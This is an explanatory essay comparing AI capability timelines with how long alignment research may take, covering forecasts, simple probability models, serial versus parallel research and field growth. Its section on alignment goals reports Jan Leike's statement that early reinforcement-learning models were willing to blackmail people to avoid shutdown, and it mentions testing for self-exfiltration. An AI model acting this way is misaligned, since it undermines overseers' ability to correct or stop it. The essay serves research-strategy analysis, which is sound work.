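# AI timelines and whether alignment research can finish in time

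## What AI timelines are and how they bear on alignment research

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including when the developers cannot check what the systems are doing. Many researchers expect that sufficiently capable AI could do irreversible harm. If they are right, developers have to be using alignment methods before such AI arrives, and a timeline is an estimate of how long alignment researchers have.

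People often state a timeline as a single year, usually the median of the distribution, which leaves out much of the information. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, one forecaster gave a 10 percent chance that an AI company's coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, a 50 percent chance by mid-2032, and a 90 percent chance only by 2085. The group has since revised its dates, but the example is still useful for its lopsided shape. Someone who planned around 2032 would have ignored a 10 percent chance that full automation would arrive within about two years, and another 10 percent chance that it would take sixty years or more. People loosely call timelines "short" or "long" depending on where most of the probability lies.

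### The events that forecasters try to date

The broadest end point in common use is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test, which a system could meet in any of three ways:

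- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages, as both stood in 2016.
- It could itself be the driving technology, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The term describes an effect on the world, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. The effect must also be very large. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019), Muehlhauser complained that most readers imagine something much smaller, and he charted six measures of human power and well-being to show the scale he meant. On those measures, the industrial revolution had a far larger effect than the Black Death or either world war.

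Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about the details of the definition, and these differences change their predicted dates a lot. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100 percent using tests that psychologists give to people. A system must meet the standard across the whole range of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems tested in 2025 fell short because, despite great strength in knowledge, they had serious deficits, notably in storing long-term memories. The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another, so an AGI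 forecast is close to meaningless without its definition.

Superintelligence, a later milestone, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The AI Futures Project quantifies "far" by requiring the gap between the system and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

Takeoff is the period from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence. Its length is a separate question from its starting date, since a takeoff could begin next year and proceed slowly, or begin in 2050 and last a few months. The AI Futures Project's simulations range from a takeoff of months to a fizzle, in which progress stalls until developers add more computing power. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* instead measures from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.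 Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, it gives about a 25 percent chance that this takes under a year and 50 percent that it takes under three.

The word "alignment" can also refer to different standards. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, sets a low standard. He counts the problem as solved if people have good reason to believe that a very powerful AI will not kill everyone, though he thinks even this is too hard for the field at present. A standard that also required the AI to act well on humanity's behalf would take longer to reach.

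### Comparing two durations

Engineers in most fields learn from accidents, such as bridge collapses, and improve their next designs. Alignment researchers can do the same with weak AI systems, whose failures people can survive and repair. They cannot count on doing so with a system able to take control from its developers, and a fast takeoff would leave little time between weak systems and one that capable. Whether alignment research finishes before such a system arrives therefore matters more than the date of either event.

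Let T be the number of years from now until AI systems exist that could do irreversible harm, and let A be the number of years until alignment methods adequate to those systems exist and are in use. A includes adoption because a method protects no one until developers have tested it at scale and built it into their systems. Both numbers are uncertain, so we want to estimate P(A < T), the probability that adequate methods are in use before those systems exist.

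As a hypothetical example, suppose A is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 12 years, T is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 15 years, and the two are independent. The nine possible combinations are then equally likely.

| | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A = 3** | too late | in time | in time |
| **A = 6** | too late | too late | in time |
| **A = 12** | too late | too late | in time |

Alignment finishes in time in four of the nine cases, so P(A < T) is 4/9, or 44 percent. Comparing single numbers would have been misleading here. The medians, 6 for A and 5 for T, suggest that alignment finishes too late, but the means, 7 for A and about 7.3 for T, suggest that it finishes slightly early.

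Adding two years to every T makes it 4, 7 or 17. A three-year alignment effort now finishes within the shortest timeline, and a six-year effort finishes within the middle one. Six of the nine combinations now succeed, which raises the probability of success to 67 percent. The whole gain comes from the two shorter timelines, because alignment already finished in time in every case where T was 15.

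A delay of d years helps exactly when alignment would otherwise have missed the deadline by less than d years. In the example, two combinations miss by one year, and the delay lets alignment finish in time in both. The other three failures miss by four, seven and ten years, so a third year of delay would not help. This is because the example uses only three values for each duration; with a smooth distribution, every extra month would have some value. In either case, the value of extra time depends on how likely alignment is to miss the deadline by a small margin.

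Forecasters have tried to estimate something like P(A < T) directly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 212 forecasters give a median of 1 percent and a mean of 4.5 percent on the question *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* The control problem covers alignment and also methods of restraining an AI. The forecast was 10 percent in April 2022, according to *AI safety and timelines*, a Metaculus contest essay.

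These forecasts are gloomy, but they are for a stricter question than the one above. Weak AGI may well arrive before any system that could do irreversible harm, and the forecasting question resolves "no" even if researchers solve the problem between those two points. In 2022 the forecasters did not expect that interval to be much use. Their median for the time from AGI to superintelligence was under six months, with a 25 percent chance of less than seven weeks.

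### What the example leaves out

The least realistic assumption is that T and A are independent. AI progress that brings T closer may shorten A, because stronger models are better subjects for alignment experiments and better assistants in running them. It may also lengthen A. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers in a race pass through each level of capability faster, leaving less time to study it, and that competition diverts people and AI labour from safety work.

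The direction of the correlation between A and T matters a good deal. If the values stay the same but the shortest A always comes with the shortest T, the middle with the middle and the longest with the longest, alignment succeeds in only one of three cases. Two extra years raise that to all three, because both failures were narrow. If the pairing is reversed, so that the shortest T comes with the longest A, the chance of success also starts at one in three, but the same two years raise it only to two in three. A and T each take the same values under both pairings, so we can't tell which pairing holds by forecasting them separately.

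Finishing alignment research may also be a matter of degree, with no single deadline to meet. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the probability that AGI is safe as rising with research time, with diminishing returns, and approaching certainty only as research time goes to infinity. One curve with that shape is 1 − e^(−0.1t), where t is years of research. With this curve, the average chance of safety across the three values of T is 45 percent, almost the same as before. Two more years of research raise it to 55 percent, compared with 67 before. Every timeline gains something, from about 15 points for the shortest to 4 for the longest, so the short timelines still get most of the benefit.

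*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers the hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. If research had halved the hazard beforehand, the chance would be about 6 percent. Knowledge gained early reduces the risk from every later model, so early research is valuable even if nobody ever declares the problem solved. However, nobody has measured how much a month of research lowers the hazard. Most safety work probably reduces risk gradually rather than only once it is complete, but if one missing idea separates failure from success, most of the reduction would come when that idea is found.

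Developers and governments can also change T, which the example treats as outside their control. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), capabilities research and safety research use the same stock of chips, and a pause can stop capabilities research while safety research continues. The two extra years assumed this kind of delay, with T moving and A staying where it was. A delay that also kept safety researchers away from the models they needed to study would push A back too, reducing the gain.

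### The claim that alignment adds development time

So far A has applied to a whole research field. An older version of the argument concerns a single developer, who may know how to build a safe system but lack the time to do it. Its best-known statement is *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, which Yudkowsky (2017) wrote for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI alignment. He addressed it to people who accepted the orthogonality thesis (that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal) but doubted that an aligned AI would take much longer to build than an unaligned one.

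Yudkowsky compares two projects with the same ideas about AI capabilities and similar computing resources. The first builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. The second takes every possible shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on it. He proposes that the first project ordinarily needs at least 50 percent or two years more serial time than the second, whichever is less. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, so adding staff doesn't shorten it.

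"Whichever is less" makes the claim more modest than it sounds. If the reckless project takes one year, the careful one needs at least eighteen months. If the reckless project takes ten years, the careful one needs at least twelve years, which is only 20 percent more.

Part of the case draws on other kinds of engineering. Yudkowsky lists six demands, among them avoiding a single catastrophic failure and working correctly in a new situation that engineers cannot test beforehand, and says that taking any one of them seriously normally adds 50% to development time. An aligned AI would have to meet several at once. He points to space probes that nobody can repair after launch, and to NASA software that was almost free of bugs but cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. The rest of the case concerns what a careful AI project would do. It would build extra components for monitoring, perhaps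 including a separate AI to inspect the first. It would route major decisions through people, so it could move only as fast as they decided. When something surprising happened, it would stop to find the cause, while a less careful project would patch the symptom and carry on.

Yudkowsky is arguing by analogy, and he offers the 50 percent as his understanding of what is normal, without data on project lengths. Cost per line of code also differs from calendar time. A sceptic could add that some safety work makes a product more useful, so a corner-cutting developer would do it too and the gap would narrow. Still, Yudkowsky's claim is modest enough that the sceptic has to defend the odd position that a team can make novel software reliable on its first real test with almost no extra time.

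If the claim holds, a careful developer needs a lead over its closest rival that is longer than the time alignment adds. In July 2017, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, listed ways a team could use up such a lead. In *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, he imagined a team that could have a self-improving system within a year if it built recklessly. The team tries to install alarms for dangerous lines of reasoning, finds that it cannot read the system's internal processing, and has to redesign large parts of the system. Many of the repairs on the list take months. Soares later warned against treating the list as a representative sample of the difficulties. He expected the real trouble to start earlier, with developers who did not understand their system well enough to repair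 it at all. According to the introduction to the published list, a safety-conscious group needs a lead of more than a year.

Even that may be too little for a developer who leaves alignment until the end. In its December strategy, MIRI (2017) also wanted a careful project with a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. But it did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them without delays of several years. It therefore proposed steering research towards designs that people could understand from the start. This moves much of the work in A to the years before anyone has a lead.

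## How much time forecasters now expect

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will rival human experts range from 2027 to 2050. Some of this spread exists because forecasters are predicting different events, but much of it comes from real disagreement about how AI progress works.

### The forecasts as of November 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts. It dates a series of milestones:

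- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** the AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

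In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave two median forecasts for the Automated Coder, mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. The dates had barely changed by August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made explicit that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The forecasts changed much more in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

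The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10-percent professional on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's June write-up put the probability of that at 80 percent, so the median without this assumption would be later.

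Metaculus runs separate questions on "weakly general" AI and on a stricter kind of general AI whose criteria include robotics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses the 2023 survey of AI academics, which had separate questions on machines that outperform people at every task and on the full automation of labour.

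OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI has not given a probability of meeting that target. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction precise enough to test, and considers it unlikely to come true.

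| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
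| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, stricter question | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Survey in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | median 2047 |
| Survey in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Full automation of labour | median 2116 |

### How much the definitions explain

The two survey medians are 69 years apart. The earlier one concerns what machines could do, while the later one, for full automation of labour, also depends on employers deploying them. But employers are unlikely to wait 69 years to use machines that outperform people at everything, so some of the gap probably reflects how people answer survey questions. Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the same definition can change the answer by ten to fifteen years.

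Some forecasts that look contradictory are compatible. For example, an AI company could automate its own research in 2028 with a system that is still poor at legal or medical work, and AGI by the institute's definition could still be decades away. Other forecasts can't be compared because they don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ends its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" but never defines the term, so, as Lee points out, nobody can grade the prediction next year.

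But different definitions can't explain the gap between the November forecast and the expert panel's. Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires at least as much ability as the institute's AGI, and Lifland and his co-authors give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The panel's median is more than twenty years later. The panel answered about six months earlier and did not have to assume there would be no slowdown, but these differences seem too small to explain a gap of two decades. Sarma and colleagues found more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

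### Whether AI-driven research compounds

If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up the research further. Forecasters who expect this loop to be strong predict earlier dates than those who expect it to be slowed by shortages of computing power, data or time for experiments.

The November revision rested mainly on new evidence about this loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the AI Futures Project's August model, a speed-up of that size by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

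Lifland and colleagues then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher by extending the recent trend in AI systems' research taste (their skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line. This gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty about the inputs. Other simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, in which automation keeps speeding up research, gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The continued speedup therefore brings this milestone forward by only about half a year compared with the straight-line forecast. Most of the change since August comes from believing that the recent pace is real and will continue.

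There are reasons to doubt both. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's caveats that the index of progress favours tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a lot on trust. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it as saying that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and that it was not confident in the result. BetaKit (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also sees no evidence of a slowdown within four years.

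Alignment itself could slow AI progress. In the August update, Brendan Halstead suggested that AI companies might find it harder to make their systems trustworthy than to make them technically skilled, in which case the speed-up from AI would level off until alignment improved. If he is right, slow alignment research would push back both T and A, at least for a while. That gives some hope, although developers in a hurry might use the untrustworthy systems anyway.

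### Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

METR's best-known measure is a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR put very weak and very strong models on one scale by combining three sets of tasks, ranging from snippets of software work, which take a person 1 to 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reports that time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough to show where the strongest models begin to fail. The problem was visible by late 2025,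 when METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper bound of over 20 hours. METR thought the high upper bound was probably noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from a ten-hour horizon to one working year, or about 2,000 hours, takes between seven and eight doublings. Those doublings take a little under two years at the faster rate and a little over four at the slower one.

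Forecasters must also guess what horizon would be enough, because nobody knows. In April, Kokotajlo cut his requirement for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He uses the horizon at 80 percent reliability, which is much shorter and was 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. With his doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

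The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about twenty times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's suite, up from an earlier expectation of four times. It estimates that horizons on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's suite might then manage 200-hour projects when checking is easy, but only three to five hours of ordinary company work. Forecasters who think AI research consists mostly of checkable tasks will therefore expect automation sooner than those who think it depends on judgement that nobody can score quickly.

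Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project gave more weight in August to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

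Uplift reflects real work better than a benchmark score does, but it is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. Starting the same calculation from 1.2 makes the date only a year later, about May 2029, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low starting point. The date therefore depends more on whether the growth continues than on today's uplift.

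### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates later and then earlier again. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AGI arriving in 2027. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that by December the project's new model gave representative dates of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than the old model. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the project graded its scenario in February 2026 and found that progress had reached about two-thirds of the expected pace. In April, Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November the whole group expected the harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

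Second Thoughts objected to the grading, arguing that the score of 65 percent mostly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction, and that the speed-up of AI research, which mattered more, was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. The objection was a good one at the time, but it is much weaker now because the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario on METR's new estimate.

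Other forecasters have mostly moved their estimates earlier. In the survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters thought AGI was about 50 years away, and by early 2026 they gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

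Short-range forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, had expected AI to reach 32 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's, but AI reached 94 percent by September.

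This record should make us trust the slower forecasts less, but it doesn't show that the fastest ones are right. Most of the questions Todd scored concern benchmarks and revenue. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. An expert who greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath could still be right about 2050 if AI systems keep excelling at problems whose answers can be checked without taking over most jobs. Given the evidence, it would be natural to find that less likely than a year ago, but nobody can yet check this judgment against an arrival date.

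A median also doesn't show how much a forecaster's uncertainty can grow. The AI Futures Project told a reader that if progress is slower than expected and the dates move later, its forecast may become less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over more years. A planner who followed only the group's medians would have gained several years in December 2025 and lost them by the following November. The next large piece of evidence could move the date either way.

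### Planning with a wide distribution

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main ways of forecasting AGI: expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios. Their paper is a broad synthesis rather than a systematic review, because much of the literature consists of blog posts and forum discussions. Language models drafted most of the prose, and the researchers checked the claims and citations. They found that forecasts had moved earlier across several methods, which they considered stronger evidence than any one method could give. But almost no AGI forecasts have resolved, so the field has little to test its accuracy against, and few outsiders have checked its most influential models.

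They therefore advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios, and to prepare for the plausible and serious ones without waiting for agreement on the odds. They also suggest deciding in advance what evidence would require a rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

As a rough calculation, suppose a planner gives one-quarter weight to the November forecast, taking 50 percent as its chance of expert-level AI before 2028, and three-quarters to the expert panel. The November forecast alone contributes about a 12 percent chance of arrival before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. The panel's 80 percent chance of AGI this century and its median of 2050 together imply a 60 percent chance that AGI comes after 2050 or not this century, which contributes 45 percent. So even a planner who mostly sides with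 the slower forecasters should allow at least a one-in-nine chance that little more than a year remains, and nearly a one-in-two chance that there are more than two decades left.

Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, institutions would have to do much of the preparation the review recommends in less time, and AGI may arrive before some of it is done.

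## How long alignment research could take, and how much of it can be done in parallel

People estimating how long alignment research will take have much less evidence than people forecasting AI progress, who at least have benchmarks and time horizons to argue over. They disagree about what the finished work would look like, and depending on the answer, it could be months or decades away.

### What would count as finished

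The most demanding goal is a method that works on superintelligence. OpenAI adopted this goal in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), admitting that it had no way to steer or control such a system. The standard training method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a model's answers and then trains the model to give answers they would rate highly. This method fails once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI also said that a solution had to come with evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

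Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team, said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) that he didn't know what the final method would look like and didn't think anyone else did. He wanted more confidence than tests alone could give, so he hoped for a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees or some formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification).

Leike's own plan therefore aimed lower. His team would build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, make sure it was trustworthy, and hand most of the remaining work to it. He has since moved to Anthropic and still defends this goal in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). He argues that people can understand the work of a researcher at their own level, and that if humans could have worked out how to align superintelligence, a system as capable as they are could do it too.

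Filan doubted that this was much easier. A useful automated researcher would have to be creative, plan towards distant goals and understand misalignment very well, and these abilities are worrying in a system nobody fully trusts yet. By the time people had aligned it, they might have solved most of the problem themselves. Leike replied that nobody knows in which order AI systems will acquire these skills, and that developers could give the system small, self-contained tasks and test it for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself off the company's computers.

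If Leike is right, people can stop doing the research themselves earlier, but A, the time until adequate methods are in use, also includes the time the automated researcher needs to do its part. A company that had a trustworthy automated researcher two months before a rival built superintelligence would have reached Leike's goal but might still be too late.

The easiest goal is adequate safety for the next model, and the evidence suggests that this takes months. Leike reports that most of the early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with some new training data and changes to its reinforcement learning. This kind of behaviour fell to essentially zero in its tests starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025, four months after Claude Opus 4. But developers have to meet this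 goal again with every new model. Their current methods also depend on people being able to read what a model has done and see what is wrong with it, so even after a long run of successes, these methods could fail on the first model whose actions people can't follow.

### Work that extra researchers can't speed up

However we define the goal, the time alignment research takes depends on whether the work can be divided. In 2022 Nate Soares argued that much of it cannot be. He imagined an alignment problem that needs 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each. Four groups could work on these in parallel, but adding more people would not finish any of them in under 25 years.

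If AGI is 26 years away in this example, the field has just enough time to finish. If some alignment researchers' work then brings AGI two years closer, the field falls a year short, even if that work completed all 900 years of the divisible research. Soares was answering people at AI companies who said that their research advanced alignment more than capabilities. He thought that most of them were using up scarce serial time to get parallel work done sooner, which mattered less.

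His evidence came from the history of mathematics and physics. He doubted that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without spending years alone rethinking the basic concepts. He also thought that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, which a new generation has to learn before it can replace them. If alignment needed three rounds of this, five years would not be enough, however many people worked on it. He thought studying how current models behave was much easier to divide, since many people can make observations at once.

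We can put the distinction into a formula:

duration = serial years + parallel researcher-years ÷ number of researchers

Suppose the work needs 3 serial years and 600 parallel researcher-years.

| Researchers | Serial part | Parallel part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| 600 | 3 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| 3,000 | 3 years | 0.2 years | 3.2 years |

Going from 300 researchers to 600 saves a year. Adding another 2,400 saves less than ten months, and no amount of hiring brings the total time below three years. If dangerous AI is four and a half years away, a field of 300 would finish too late, but doubling it would be enough to meet the deadline. If dangerous AI is two and a half years away, hiring alone isn't enough, but a field of 3,000 could finish in time if dangerous AI were delayed by a year.

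The formula assumes that one part of the work, serial or parallel, must finish before the other starts. If both can happen at once, as in Soares's example, the total time is that of the longer part, which is three years in every row of the table. The formula also treats all researchers as equally good and ignores the time needed to train them. AI systems that did research would add a great many workers, and if they also thought faster than people, they might shorten the serial part.

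Several commenters on Soares's argument doubted that alignment requires such a long stretch of serial work. One pointed out that all his examples were mathematical or theoretical, and that such work is unusually hard to divide. Engineering is much easier to divide, which is why technology advances so quickly in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to do it even in principle. Once somebody found the right framework, many engineers could help build on it.

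This disagreement partly depends on the goal. Making the next model safe already looks like engineering, and Anthropic's four months fit that description. A method for superintelligence might need new theory first. One commenter similarly argued that a practical craft of alignment could be enough if it always stayed ahead of current models and each generation of aligned AI helped with the next.

A different objection is that some serial work can't begin until models are good enough to study. The comments gave an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers can understand most of the patterns that individual parts respond to in a large network trained on a wide range of photographs, but little of what they respond to in a small network trained on handwritten digits. If later discoveries also depend on better models, progress in capabilities uses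 up calendar time but also lets the next stage of serial work begin. Whether that is worth the lost time depends on how much researchers learn from each better model, which nobody has measured.

Commenters also questioned whether anyone can tell in advance which work must be done in sequence. Researchers may need the results of parallel work to find out, and if everyone in the field moved to theory, they might pick the wrong theory. I think this is a better reason to keep a mixture of research than to ignore Soares, whose main warning was about giving up calendar time.

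### How many researchers there are

The fullest public count of the people doing this work is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He listed organisations and estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and research output. He found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, at 67 active organisations, and another 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. A curve fitted to the technical numbers since 2010 grows 21 percent a year.

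The real figure is probably higher. McAleese listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and readers thought these numbers were low. One noticed that he had also raised his figures for earlier years, and suggested that he might be missing a third to a half of the field. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method. The new model uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since it was founded, which exaggerates the early numbers and makes growth look slower than it was.

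A field of 600 people growing at 21 percent a year takes more than eight years to reach 3,000. In the example above, those extra people would save less than ten months, and at that growth rate most of them would join long after the work was over. Faster growth looks possible. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an essay by a researcher who has followed the field since 2009, applications to the training programme MATS rose from 460 in summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later, and the shortage is of funding rather than candidates.

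Capabilities research may be growing faster than technical safety research. A reader of McAleese's count put capabilities growth at 30 to 40 percent a year. If capabilities research grows by 35 percent a year and technical safety by 21 percent, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would fall by about 40 percent in five years.

Very few of the 604 people McAleese counted work on the kind of theory that Soares considered the bottleneck. The active organisations he classes under agent foundations (the theory of what goals and agents are) or theoretical safety research have about 12 staff in total. Larger organisations also employ some theorists, who aren't included in that figure. But if the serial part of alignment is mostly theory, the field's growth since 2020 has done little to speed it up.

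### Starting before the systems exist

Researchers who start early because alignment may require a long series of sequential steps risk working on the wrong problem. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord (2014) used the term nearsightedness for the difficulty of seeing what form a distant threat will take. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may discover that a different kind matters more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

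Some early alignment work suffered from this. *AI Alignment is the Default*, an essay on Nicholas Decker's blog, points out that in the 2000s people on the forum LessWrong imagined AI as a discrete program that was an agent from the start, and did not anticipate machine learning. For example, they worried about how a programmer could write down human values in enough detail. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calls that worry obsolete for large language models, which learn a great deal about human values from their training text. But an AI that understands what people want may still not care about it, and the essay considers most of the concerns Yudkowsky listed in 2022 still valid.

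Ord also gave reasons to act early. Changing direction and acquiring lasting skills are worth more the sooner they happen. Early work can also recruit people, and an hour spent building a movement might lead to a hundred hours of work later. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on these things and leaving most direct research until afterwards. His remaining reason was what he called serial depth. Deep research may have to be done in sequence, just as builders have to finish the ninth floor of a skyscraper before they start the tenth. He was least sure about this factor. Examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, far less than the 25 years in Soares's example.

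Ord later added an argument from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some direct research early. If AI arrives sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's contribution will matter more. For example, a field of 600 researchers that grows by 21 percent a year does about 2,200 researcher-years of work in three years and 16,400 in ten. One more researcher-year is about seven times as large a share of the three-year total as of the ten-year total. Early research is therefore a hedge against AI arriving early, even if most of that research turns out to be premature.

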